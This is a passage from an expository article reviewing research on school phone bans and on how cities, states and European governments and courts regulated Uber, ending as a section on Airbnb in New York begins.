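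By then there was little serious dispute about the phone itself. New York had passed its driving law while ownership was still rising, but by 2015, 92 per cent of American adults had a mobile phone, according to Benton Institute's *Americans' Views on Mobile Etiquette*. Worldwide, almost three-quarters of people aged ten and over owned one in 2022, the year before UNESCO began counting school bans. The driving laws and school bans restricted phones in certain places, such as cars and classrooms, and often for certain ages, but did not stop anyone from buying one. Adults could vote for a school ban without giving up anything themselves, while the people it restricted were mostly too young to vote. Many of them disliked it, with 41 per cent of American teenagers supporting a ban in the Pew survey cited in Houston Majic's *Cell Phone Bans Haven't Improved Test Scores* (2026).

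### Do school bans work?

Governments restricted phones in schools before they had much evidence. In October 2025 the economist David Figlio told Chalkbeat that the available evidence was "largely people's hunches" (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025). He and Umut Özek had just studied a large Florida school district that made pupils keep their phones silent and in their bags all day. Every school had the same ban, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before it with schools where they had not, expecting the ban to have more effect in the first group.

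Suspensions in the first month of the ban were 25 per cent higher than in the same month a year earlier, and in-school suspensions of Black boys rose 30 per cent in the schools with the heaviest previous phone use, according to NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* (2025). Suspensions were back near their old level by the start of the next school year. Test scores did not change in the first year but rose by 1.1 percentiles in the second year's spring tests. Unexcused absences also fell in the schools where pupils had used phones most, which may account for up to half of the gain in scores.

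Two larger studies followed in 2026, both of lockable pouches. Pupils seal their phones in a fabric pouch with a magnetic lock on arrival and carry it until the school unlocks it at the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) used sales records from Yondr, the main supplier, to find out when each school adopted pouches, then compared changes in those schools with changes over the same years in similar schools that had not adopted them.

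The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Test scores did not change on average. High schools gained about 0.024 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread), enough to lift a student in the middle of the range by about one place in a hundred. The gain was clearest in maths. Middle school scores fell by about half as much. Attendance and online bullying did not measurably improve either. Suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year and then returned to normal. Students' reported well-being fell at first, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 of a standard deviation higher than before.

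*Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) used individual pupils' scores, whereas Allcott's team had only school averages. It followed 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools from 2021 to 2026 and measured how much each one improved between autumn and spring. Pouches added about 0.01 of a standard deviation a year in both reading and maths, which the researchers put at one to two weeks of extra teaching, or about half of what American pupils had been losing each year before the pandemic. Fewer students had a very bad year in reading, but those who started the year behind did not gain more than the rest. The study found similar gains under the state laws that took effect in 2025–26, but the researchers treated this result with caution because scores in those states had already been moving differently.

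The two pouch studies produced closer estimates than their conclusions suggest. Barshay (2026) pointed out in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that Allcott's team could rule out an average gain above about 0.008 of a standard deviation, while the Harvard-led estimate for reading and maths combined was 0.0087. The researchers disagree about whether such gains accumulate. Thomas Kane, who worked on the Harvard-led study, argues that small yearly improvements become large ones, and that a pouch costing about $25 is better value than tutoring that costs thousands of dollars a pupil. Thomas Dee, who worked on Allcott's study, called the early results largely disappointing in ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) and said he was not comfortable projecting such small estimates forward.

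The evidence so far favours Dee's view. If pupils kept each year's gain, schools two or three years into a ban should already be ahead by more than Allcott's upper limit. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different tests and new pupils join a school every year, but nobody has yet shown gains building up in practice.

Studies from other countries have found mixed results. Bans raised the scores of weaker pupils in England, had no measurable effect in Sweden, and in Norway improved grades and mental health for girls only, according to The Hechinger Report. The study with the strongest design was a randomised trial with 17,000 college students in the Indian state of Odisha. Students assigned to leave their phones in cubbyholes before lectures earned better grades, with the largest gains among the weakest. The Indian classrooms had few laptops, so removing the phones may have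 removed nearly every digital distraction, whereas American pupils who give up a phone often still have a school laptop to play games on.

Critics also object that the rules are hard to keep enforcing. For *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) surveyed American teenagers at the start and end of the 2025–26 school year. The share who used their phones in core lessons rose from 28 to 42 per cent, and 44 per cent said their teachers had become less strict. Use rose less in schools that banned phones all day. But the share who said the rules made them less happy fell from 48 per cent in October to 27 per cent in May.

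Figlio suggests the gains may also be so small because most of the harm phones do to learning happens outside school, through lost sleep and hurried homework. A ban that ends with the school day can do little about either.

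## Uber in New York and the American states

Governments began restricting phones in schools decades after the first handheld model went on sale. Uber, by contrast, was in trouble with regulators within months of its launch, because American cities had licensed taxis since the early twentieth century. In most large cities, only licensed cabs could pick up passengers in the street, and officials set the fares. Many councils also limited the number of cabs. Limousine firms faced lighter rules, but their customers had to book in advance.

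In 2010, regulators ordered Uber, then a limousine service called UberCab, to stop running an unlicensed taxi business. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) describes a bigger change in 2012. That June, Lyft and a smaller company called Sidecar launched apps that let unlicensed drivers carry passengers in their own cars for a suggested fare. Uber copied the idea a month later with UberX, but set the fare itself. All three companies maintained that they were software companies, so the rules for transport companies did not apply to them.

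California's regulator first fined the ride-hailing companies, then in September 2013 created a new legal category for them, the "transportation network company". Companies in this category had to check their drivers' criminal records and insure their trips. The rules let the companies set fares and did not limit the number of cars. Lawmakers across the country later adopted the same category.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe this pattern in two steps. First, a newcomer successfully disregards the existing rules, which nobody repeals. Then lawmakers regulate the newcomer separately, so two sets of rules cover much the same service. Economists have long worried about regulatory capture, in which an established industry bends its regulator to its own interests. The paper calls the Uber case "challenger capture" because the newcomer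 largely got its way.

The first step worked best if the company grew quickly. According to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for two American labour advocacy groups, the ride-hailing companies gave passengers free rides and paid the fines of drivers caught operating illegally. Uber also built software that identified public officials and stopped them from hailing a car. If a city took a year or two to enforce its rules, thousands of residents might by then rely on the service.

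### New York's first attempt at a cap

Uber followed the law more closely in New York than in most places. The city already had a category for cars that customers book in advance, and Uber's drivers there held licences from the Taxi and Limousine Commission. When Lyft tried to start with unlicensed drivers in July 2014, the authorities took it to court, and within weeks it agreed to use licensed ones. This supports *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022), which compared New York with Madrid and Berlin and argued that companies like Uber often adapt to local rules while continuing to challenge them.

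The dispute in New York was therefore about the number of cars. A yellow cab needed a medallion to pick up passengers in the street. Medallions were permits that their owners could sell, and the city had issued fewer than 14,000. At the peak a medallion sold for more than $1 million, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one. But the city did not limit licences for cars booked in advance, and apps that could summon these cars in minutes made them a close substitute for yellow cabs. Their number rose from about 39,000 in 2011 to about 63,000 in 2015.

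In June 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration proposed to limit the growth of the largest car-service companies to 1 per cent a year while the city studied traffic. The sociologist Edward Walker described Uber's campaign against the cap in *The New York Times* that August. Customers who opened the app saw an option called "de Blasio's Uber", which showed no cars available and sent them to a petition against the cap. Uber offered free rides to a rally at City Hall, and the mayor and council received 17,000 emails opposing the plan. The company also paid for television advertisements, automated phone calls and mass mailings, and David Plouffe, a former strategist for Barack Obama, advised it.

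Uber argued that the cap would hurt people in the outer boroughs and in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, where yellow cabs rarely went. It also pointed out that the taxi industry had donated heavily to de Blasio's election campaign. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with Uber, and on 22 July the city postponed the cap until it had finished the traffic study. The study, published the following January, did not find ride-hailing to be the main cause of slower traffic, and the mayor dropped the plan.

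Walker thought the campaign threatened the distinction between real citizen organising and "astroturf", which looks like a popular movement but serves the sponsor who organised it. Emails prompted by an app are easy to send, and 17,000 of them came to about one for every 500 New Yorkers. But the senders may still have meant what they said, since many New Yorkers had good reason to want more cars, especially if taxis had refused to take them home.

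### Platform power

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, named the kind of influence Uber used in 2015 "platform power". Platform power is the political influence a company gains because many consumers depend on its service and will defend it. Businesses have usually influenced politicians through lobbying and donations, or by threatening to take investment and jobs elsewhere. A company with platform power also benefits because politicians expect voters to punish anyone who takes away a service they use every day. It may not need to lobby at all if politicians are reluctant to propose a restriction.

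Size alone does not give a company this power. People depend on their electricity supplier, but they do not love it and are glad to have the state control its prices. They may love a toy company without depending on it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that people both depend on the largest platforms and love them, and that these companies can reach their customers directly through the phone. Such companies may therefore welcome a public fight, while most businesses would rather deal quietly with a regulator.

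Consumers' support breaks down when an issue sets their interests directly against the company's, as scandals over personal data did for Facebook, or when events lead people to think as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, for example, unions persuaded the public to see Uber as a matter of unpaid tax. Support can also do little for a company when its users do not vote where the decision is made. Most of Uber's passengers are local residents, whereas Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere. Judges and independent regulators are less exposed to consumer pressure than elected politicians, and Culpepper and Thelen expected them to pose the biggest threat to platform power.

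The theory is hard to test, because companies with many loyal customers usually have many lobbyists too. Uber used both in New York in 2015, and nobody can say what its customers would have achieved without the television advertisements. Between 2011 and 2015, American cities were more likely to ban ride-hailing if their politicians faced little competition for their seats. This fits the theory, since politicians in safe seats have less reason to fear angry passengers, but the same pattern would appear if those politicians had older ties to the taxi trade.

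### Why the cap passed in 2018

On 8 August 2018 the New York City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for cars booked in advance, except wheelchair-accessible vehicles, for a year while the city studied the industry. It also required the taxi commission to set minimum pay for app drivers. The council passed these measures even though Uber had many more customers in the city by then, which on a simple reading of platform power should have made it harder to beat.

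Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, explained the reversal by the coalitions on each side. He used discourse network analysis, recording who publicly made which arguments and linking the people and organisations that made the same ones. In his account, a regulation's success depends on whether its supporters can bring together a broad coalition. The mayor's side could not do this in 2015, when passengers, politicians and minority communities spoke for Uber.

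By 2018 New Yorkers had more to object to. The city had more than 100,000 cars for hire outside the yellow cab fleet, most of them working for the apps, and people in Manhattan traffic could see how many there were. The state had already approved a surcharge on taxi and ride-hailing trips in the busiest part of Manhattan. Drivers were also in distress. Collier and colleagues reported in 2017 that a medallion had fallen to a fifth of its 2013 value, which left many owners with loans they could not repay. In the months before the vote, six professional drivers died by suicide. One of them, Douglas Schifter, who drove hired limousines, had written that the city's politicians had let too many cars onto the streets.

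Uber caused only part of this distress. Lenders had encouraged drivers to take out loans far larger than they could repay from driving a cab, and the city had profited from selling medallions at high prices. But the council could quickly pass a cap on new cars, and the cap helped two groups that might have opposed each other. Yellow cab drivers wanted fewer competitors, and app drivers, who faced growing competition from each other, wanted higher pay. A study for the taxi commission found that about 85 per cent of app drivers earned less than the proposed minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, whose members included both yellow cab and app drivers, campaigned for the cap.

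Supporters of the cap could therefore present it as help for struggling workers, whereas in 2015 it had looked more like a favour to taxi owners who had donated to the mayor. Uber again warned of longer waits and argued, with support from civil rights leaders, that yellow cabs discriminated against Black passengers. Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival offered $100 million to help struggling medallion owners if the council gave up the cap, but the council refused. Uber's reputation had also suffered from a year of scandals over sexual harassment and its treatment of regulators, which had forced out its chief executive.

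Too much changed between 2015 and 2018 to tell from this comparison which change mattered most. Passengers may also have had less to lose in 2018. The 2015 cap would have held back a service that was still spreading, whereas the 2018 cap left more than 100,000 cars on the road, and few people would notice an immediate difference. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's theory well enough. Voters were thinking about drivers and traffic as well as their next ride, and a politician could vote for the cap without taking Uber away from anyone.

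The city kept the freeze after the first year, though with changing exemptions, and Uber lost a lawsuit challenging it in 2019. The cap also hurt new drivers. Licences became scarce, so those without one usually had to rent a car from someone who had one, much as cab drivers had long rented from medallion owners. The minimum pay rules took effect in February 2019 and covered some of the time drivers spent waiting for a passenger. In 2021, after a hunger strike by drivers, the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans for medallion owners.

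### How states overrode the cities

New York City could cap ride-hailing cars partly because the state had left it in charge of them. When the legislature authorised ride-hailing in the rest of the state in 2017, it kept the city's system in place. Most American cities lost much of their power over ride-hailing to state preemption laws, though Mobility Lab also lists Pennsylvania, Maryland and Nevada among the states that made exceptions for a major city.

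Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über Regulation*, found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing. Cities seldom enforced their rules harshly, even when the companies were operating illegally. Organised taxi interests made cities somewhat less accepting, but regulators generally seemed to prefer the ride-hailing companies. Tzur's explanation, which is close to Culpepper and Thelen's, is that taxi owners have more at stake than any one passenger, but an app can offset this by telling passengers that the service is under threat and letting them protest with a tap.

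But many of the cities that approved ride-hailing attached conditions, and the companies preferred one set of state rules to dozens of local ones. Colorado was the first state to provide such rules, in 2014. Collier and colleagues counted 34 states with ride-hailing laws by August 2016. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute later counted 39 with a full regulatory framework, often explicitly overriding city rules, and six more that regulated only insurance. In January 2018, Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had removed "some or all" of their cities' authority over ride-hailing. They used the broadest definition and wanted the laws reversed, but all three counts show a rapid shift to state control. Only gun laws had a comparable record, with 43 states barring cities from nearly all firearms regulation, and the gun lobby had taken far longer to achieve that.

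In 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks on ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft said that their own background checks were adequate and that fingerprinting would slow recruitment, which mattered because their drivers often left within a year. They forced a referendum, spent more than $8 million on it and warned that they would leave the city if they lost. In May 2016 about 56 per cent of voters sided with the council, and the companies suspended service within days. A year later the Texas legislature replaced the ordinances of Austin and other cities with a state law that did not require fingerprints, and both companies returned.

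The Austin vote fits poorly with the idea of platform power. Uber had many customers in the city, and the companies contacted them directly and outspent their opponents many times over, but they still lost. Their threat to leave may have made the vote about who governed the city. They later won in the state legislature, where ordinary lobbying counted for more and few members represented Austin voters. Borkholder and colleagues counted 370 active Uber lobbyists in 44 states in 2016 and reported that the company had drafted or helped draft bills in Oregon and Ohio.

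Supporters of state laws argued that a driver may cross several city boundaries in one shift and cannot be expected to obey different rules in each city. This is a reasonable argument for common rules on insurance and background checks, but a much weaker one against a city's power to manage its own traffic, which is a local problem. It also does little to explain why many of the state laws declared drivers independent contractors, a matter cities had never decided. Gali Racabi, a labour law scholar quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *State TNC and MC Legislation* (2018), observed that a business once known for asking forgiveness instead of permission had "institutionalized its interests in state law".

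### Employees or contractors

In the United States, minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance laws generally protect employees but not independent contractors, who are legally in business for themselves. Uber said its drivers were contractors because they chose when to work and which trips to accept. The drivers' lawyers replied that Uber set the fares, rated the drivers and could remove them from the app. Uber's position had some support among drivers, many of whom worked a few hours a week around another job and valued the flexibility. Others drove full time and had bought a car to do it.

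Drivers with such different needs found it hard to organise. Most of their protests drew fewer than 30 people, according to Collier and colleagues, and the largest, in New York in 2014, drew just over a thousand. When drivers strike by turning off their apps together, the software detects a shortage and raises fares, which tempts other drivers to log on. Before the 2016 Super Bowl in San Francisco, organisers called for a boycott, but few drivers joined and many had not heard of it.

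Lawyers and unions therefore took up the drivers' case. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay up to $100 million to settle a large class action in California, but the judge rejected the settlement as unfair to the drivers. An appeal court then ruled that most of the drivers could not sue as a group because their contracts sent disputes to private arbitration. Uber settled the remaining claims for $20 million in 2019, and its drivers remained contractors. The arbitration clauses had kept most of the dispute away from judges, who were supposed to be the greater danger to platform power.

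The law then moved in the drivers' favour. In 2018 California's Supreme Court adopted a stricter test, under which a worker counts as an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The legislature wrote the test into a statute, AB 5, the following year. The second condition was the hardest for Uber, which had to maintain that driving passengers was not its usual business because it was a software company, as it had claimed since 2012. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeal court suspended the order hours before they were due to shut down.

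The companies had meanwhile put their own law on the November ballot. Proposition 22 made app drivers contractors but promised them at least 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, a payment per mile for expenses, accident insurance, and help with health insurance if they drove enough hours. The wage guarantee covered only the time from accepting a trip to finishing it, so waiting time was unpaid. Most amendments would require a seven-eighths vote of the legislature. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, while their opponents, mostly unions, spent about $20 million. It was then the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history. Uber also campaigned inside its app. In an interview for Good Authority before the vote, Thelen described the campaign as bypassing existing law by appealing directly to the public, and attributed the strength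 of such companies in America partly to weak unions and plentiful capital.

Proposition 22 passed with about 59 per cent of the vote. The two sides disagreed about what was good for drivers, and the side with ten times the money had more chances to explain its view. But the money did not guarantee the result, as Austin had shown. Many Californians may have believed that drivers wanted to stay independent, or may have feared higher fares. Public First's *Ridesharing in Review*, a consultancy report sympathetic to the industry, presents the measure as a success that gave drivers core benefits and kept their work flexible. It argues that full employment status reduces the number of drivers and raises prices.

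A union and several drivers challenged the measure in court. A judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in July 2024. Unions then turned to bargaining. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, negotiated with Uber and Lyft, that lets ride-hailing drivers form a union and negotiate their pay while remaining contractors. The companies got a separate law that reduced the insurance they had to carry.

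## Uber in Europe: strikes, bans and court rulings

American taxi owners mostly fought Uber in city halls and courtrooms, while European drivers also blocked streets. On the afternoon of 11 June 2014, they stopped traffic in London, Paris, Madrid, Berlin and several other cities. In London, several thousand black cabs filled the roads around Trafalgar Square.

The London cab drivers protested peacefully over a narrow legal complaint and won almost nothing. To drive a black cab, a person must pass the Knowledge, a test of the city's streets that usually takes three years or more to prepare for. In return, only black cabs may pick up passengers in the street or charge by a meter. Uber's London drivers held licences for minicabs, which customers must book in advance. The cab drivers argued that a phone used to charge by time and distance was a meter, and wanted Transport for London (TfL), which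 licenses both trades, to forbid it. TfL disagreed but asked the High Court to decide, and in October 2015 the court ruled that Uber's app was not a meter. TfL also proposed a compulsory five-minute wait between booking a minicab and setting off, but dropped the idea in January 2016 after Uber's customers petitioned against it.

The Paris protests turned violent. A taxi licence there could cost around €200,000, so drivers who had borrowed to buy one were in much the same position as New York's medallion owners. Their main target was UberPop, a service in which unlicensed drivers used their own cars, like UberX in the United States. (In Europe, UberX drivers are licensed.) A French law had prohibited services like UberPop since January 2015, but Uber kept running UberPop while it challenged the law. On 25 June 2015 taxi drivers held a national strike, blocked roads to the Paris airports and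 burned tyres. Some attacked cars they thought were working for Uber. The interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, reported 70 damaged vehicles and seven injured police officers.

Cazeneuve condemned the violence but told the Paris police chief to ban UberPop. Police detained two Uber managers a few days later, and Uber suspended UberPop in France on 3 July. That September, the Constitutional Council upheld the existing law that the drivers had been asking the state to enforce, so the strike probably hastened an outcome that was coming anyway.

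Uber's licensed drivers continued to work in Paris. Many of them, like many in London, came from immigrant families. Thelen (2018) observed in *Regulating Uber* that the British dispute set the mostly white, middle-class drivers of black cabs against immigrants and people of colour who had turned to platform work because other jobs were closed to them, and she saw something similar in France. A rule that protected one group of workers could therefore shut out a poorer one.

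Uber said sign-ups in London on the day of the 2014 protest were 850 per cent higher than on the previous Wednesday. The news coverage must have introduced the app to many people, and anyone stranded without a cab had a reason to try it. But Uber did not publish the underlying numbers, and one day's sign-ups do not show how many new customers stayed. Uber was also growing quickly in cities without strikes. In Paris, any free publicity was worth less to Uber than the service it had to withdraw.

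### Germany, Sweden and the United States

Thelen asked why governments treated Uber so differently. Germany shut down UberPop, Sweden changed its rules to accommodate Uber but made it comply with licensing and tax law, and most American cities rewrote their taxi rules to suit it. The strictness of the earlier taxi rules does not explain the difference. Germany and the United States both regulated taxis tightly, while Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990 but ended up stricter with Uber than the United States. Good public transport does not explain it either, since both Sweden and Germany have it, and neither does party politics, since the main parties in each country largely agreed.

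She argues that each country's institutions turned Uber into a different problem, which brought different opponents into the dispute. She collected 631 articles published in major newspapers up to June 2016 and recorded the issues and participants in each. The taxi industry appeared in 58 per cent of the German articles, but only 23 per cent of the American and 20 per cent of the Swedish ones. Tax authorities appeared in 28 per cent of the Swedish articles, but were not among the five most common participants in Germany or the United States.

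In Germany the main issue was unfair competition. Taxi firms had national associations that could act for the whole trade. After UberPop arrived in April 2014, a national taxi-booking service sued, and by September it had won an injunction covering the entire country. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015. Uber had no time to grow as it had in America, where more drivers meant shorter waits and lower prices, which attracted more passengers and then more drivers. Even in Munich, customers waited a long time for a car. Judges were deciding whether Uber had broken the law, so its popularity was irrelevant. Ministers from both main parties condemned the company. The head of the Federal Cartel Office, which protects competition, was a rare dissenter who thought the taxi market might need some reform.

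The Swedish dispute was about tax. Uber resembled existing Swedish taxi brands, which also owned no cars and employed no drivers, so its arrival caused little trouble at first. But passengers' payments went to Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, which sent 80 per cent to the driver, and the Swedish tax agency had no record of the transfers. Cars had to carry a taximeter, but the app calculated the fare, so drivers typically set the meter to 90 kronor regardless of the trip's length. Taxes pay for most Swedish benefits, which people receive whether or not they have an employer. Unions, taxi firms and tax officials could therefore present Uber as a threat to the welfare system. Courts convicted 21 Uber drivers, and Uber ended UberPop in Sweden in May 2016. A government commission then proposed letting Uber's licensed cars replace the taximeter with equipment that would report fares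 to the authorities.

Drivers' employment status mattered far more in the United States, where health insurance often comes with a job, but the dispute over it stayed mostly in the courts.

Newspaper coverage is imperfect evidence for this argument because it can reflect the outcome of a dispute as well as its cause. German papers had little reason to write about drivers' working conditions once a court had banned most of the drivers, and Thelen notes that Uber was gone before German unions had to take a position. The speed of the German injunction may explain as much as how people framed the issue. Her strongest evidence is Sweden, which had a loosely regulated market but tightened control of Uber because the company had disrupted tax collection.

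### The Court of Justice ruling

Uber still had a possible defence in European law. The EU protects online services from national rules that require a permit to operate, and it limits the barriers countries can place on most other services. Transport falls outside those protections, and the EU had no common rules for taxi rides. If Uber was an online service that introduced drivers to passengers, as it maintained, governments would have had to justify many of their restrictions. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona had sued Uber for unfair competition, and the Spanish judge asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Uber was an online service or a transport service.

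On 20 December 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that UberPop was a transport service. It accepted that an app that only connects drivers with passengers could be an online service, but found that Uber did much more. Without the app, UberPop's amateur drivers would not have carried passengers for money, and passengers could not have found them. Uber also had decisive influence over the trip, since it set the maximum fare, collected the payment and could remove drivers for their conduct. The Court therefore treated the app as one part of a service whose main element was the ride.

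The ruling left each country free to apply its own transport law to Uber, but did not ban the company. In April 2018 the Court added that France could prosecute people for organising unlicensed rides even though it had not first sent the law to the European Commission for review, as it would have had to for a law on online services. The immediate effect was small, because Uber had already withdrawn UberPop from most of western Europe. The degree of control still mattered, and in 2020 the Court decided that a Romanian app that passed requests to licensed taxi drivers, and did not set their fares, was an online service.

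### How delay helped Uber in Poland

A government's right to apply taxi law to Uber means little if it cannot enforce that law quickly. In Poland, unlicensed drivers worked through Uber for more than five years. Mazur and Serafin (2022) use this case in *Stalling the State* to argue that companies slow governments down and use the time to build platform power. This challenges the common idea that governments fall behind only because technology moves too fast. They attended trials of Uber drivers in Cracow between November 2016 and June 2017, studied court decisions and parliamentary debates, and looked more briefly at Uber in California and at Airbnb, Facebook and Google.

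Uber entered Poland in 2014 and registered its local company as an advertising agent, then as a business consultancy. The taxi rules applied mainly to drivers, so officials in Cracow posed as passengers to catch those without a licence. Uber deactivated the officials' accounts and blocked their credit cards, so a small city office had to keep ordering new ones. Uber advised drivers to refuse their fines, which forced the city to take them to court, where Uber paid for their lawyers. In several cases the lawyer asked the court to check with Uber's Polish company whether the driver had received the fare. The court adjourned for weeks, and the company replied that it only did advertising. One judge refused such a request on the grounds that its only purpose was to prolong the trial.

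The government was divided. In 2017 the infrastructure ministry proposed a law that would let it block apps that broke the rules and let cities keep requiring drivers to pass an exam. Uber said that it welcomed new rules but wanted more discussion, and that over a million Poles used its service. The deputy prime minister, Jarosław Gowin, compared the ministry to the Luddites, and the American ambassador wrote to warn that the law would discourage investment. In April 2019 parliament passed a weaker version, which required drivers to have a licence but not to pass an exam, and allowed a phone to replace the taximeter. Uber complied at the end of September 2020, after the government granted an extension because of the pandemic.

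In late 2016 Uber said that 350,000 people in Poland had used its app at least once, and by 2021 it said 4.5 million had. These are the company's own numbers and include people who tried the app only once, but a ban would almost certainly have affected far more voters in 2021 than in 2016.

Uber was not solely responsible for the delay. Gowin had tried to deregulate taxis in 2012 but gave up after drivers protested, so blocking the new law gave him much of what he had wanted without another fight with drivers. The competition authority had also praised Uber for helping consumers. Mazur and Serafin accept that some officials wanted the delay and do not claim that it alone made Uber powerful. But licensed taxi drivers competed for years against people who did not have to meet the same requirements, and the 2019 law did nothing to make up for that.

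### Why Uber failed in the Netherlands

Mazur and Serafin called for research on cases where the approach did not work. One is the Netherlands, which Pelzer, Frenken and Boon had already studied in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (2019). Since late 2012, the Dutch government had tolerated Uber's luxury service, which broke a few minor rules. But the authorities treated UberPop as illegal from its launch in Amsterdam in July 2014, and a court agreed that December.

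Uber kept the service going and paid its drivers' fines, though the drivers still risked a criminal record. It also lobbied for a new legal category and sent the transport ministry a template taken from American state laws. It told newspapers that the taxi law of 2000 was older than Facebook and the iPhone, and that shared cars would reduce traffic and pollution. More than 16,000 people signed its petition. But the airline KLM and the bank ABN, which had signed partnerships with Uber in the autumn of 2014, ended them as the court case approached.

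In early 2015 taxi drivers in several cities chased and threatened UberPop drivers. The Royal Dutch Taxi Association had predicted violence without defending it. Officials wanted to avoid a repeat of the riots in Amsterdam after the law of 2000 opened the trade to newcomers. Inspectors stepped up prosecutions, and in March Uber's Amsterdam headquarters was raided. Pelzer and colleagues interpret the raid mainly as a signal to taxi drivers that the ministry was acting. As in Paris, violence came shortly before tougher enforcement of an existing law, and it is hard to say how much difference the violence made.

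The government modernised the taxi law in May 2015. It dropped the requirements for a taximeter and printed receipts, but still required a special number plate and an on-board computer that recorded trips and working hours, which few people would install in a family car. The state had heavily subsidised these computers, and taxi drivers had come to value them as a barrier to newcomers. Uber refused to compromise on the computer or the licence, and officials stopped talking to the company. In November 2015 Uber closed UberPop and continued with licensed drivers.

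Pelzer and colleagues blame Uber's tactics in the Netherlands. Uber was asking the ministry to change the law while breaking it every day, so the public argument was about legality instead of the future of city transport. They suggest that Uber might have done better by pausing UberPop after the court case. That is speculation, and they relied on Uber's public statements because its Dutch director never gave them an interview. Uber used the same tactics in Poland with much more success, so the tactics cannot be the whole explanation. Dutch regulators acted together and within months, before Uber had many customers.

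A large customer base could help Uber, as it did in London. In September 2017 TfL refused to renew the company's licence over safety concerns, including how it reported serious crimes. A petition to keep Uber gained 500,000 signatures within hours, according to Thelen. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court granted it a short licence with conditions after the company admitted past mistakes. Unlike UberPop, the London service had always used licensed drivers, which gave the court less reason to stop it.

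### Leaving and returning

In Spain and Germany, Uber withdrew and later returned on terms closer to those of its competitors. In December 2014 a Madrid judge ordered UberPop to stop operating throughout Spain, and Uber left. It returned to Madrid in March 2016 with professional drivers who held hire-car licences. The law allowed only one such licence for every 30 taxis, but their number still rose by 80 per cent between January 2017 and May 2018, according to Valdez. The government then wrote the limit into a statute.

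Taxi drivers in Barcelona and Madrid went on strike in January 2019 to demand tighter rules on hire cars. The Catalan government agreed to make hire-car customers book at least 15 minutes ahead, and Uber left Barcelona. Madrid's regional government made no such concession, and Uber stayed there. By 2021 Uber had returned to Barcelona, working with taxi drivers. The Court of Justice's 2017 ruling had let governments regulate Uber as transport, but in June 2023 the court ruled that Barcelona could not keep the one-in-30 limit simply to protect the taxi trade's income. It said concerns such as traffic and pollution could justify some limits.

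Uber returned to Berlin and Munich in 2016 through hire-car firms and taxi companies. German hire cars must go back to their base after each trip unless they already have another booking. The rule wastes fuel and drivers' time but keeps hire cars from working like taxis. Uber's chief executive called it "senseless" in 2018, but a 2021 reform of German transport law kept it.

### The Platform Work Directive

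Once Uber was using licensed drivers, the dispute in Europe turned to how it treated them, as it had in California. In February 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that entitles them to the minimum wage and paid holidays. EU countries reached different answers on drivers' status until governments agreed in 2024 on the Platform Work Directive, whose goals every member state must write into its own law by 2 December 2026.

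Under the directive, if a platform controls people's work, the law presumes they are its employees unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how they use automated systems to evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) says about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and cites a Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five as self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive.

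EU governments nearly abandoned the directive on platform work. Eunews (2024) reported that France voted against an earlier compromise and that Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained, which was enough to block it. The version that passed lets each country decide when a platform worker counts as an employee, according to Fortune (2024). Uber responded by calling for national laws that would give workers "the protection they deserve while maintaining the independence they prefer", the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported. Drivers who value flexible hours may agree. But under the compromise, drivers who use the same app may count as employees in one country and not in another.

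Only four of the 27 EU member states met the deadline to implement the law (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before. Germany had not published a draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government to present a bill (Eurofound, 2026). The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a whistleblower protection directive late. Unions worry that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing worker protections.

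In August 2026, without waiting for the directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

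## Airbnb in New York City

New York's inspectors found it harder to catch illegal holiday lets than officials in Cracow did to catch unlicensed Uber drivers, which they could do by ordering a ride. Airbnb gives a flat's exact address only to guests who have booked it, and the flat looks like any other from the street. New York State outlawed most of these lets in 2010, two years after Airbnb's website opened, but the city took another 13 years to find a way to enforce the law.

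### The 2010 law and the attorney general's data

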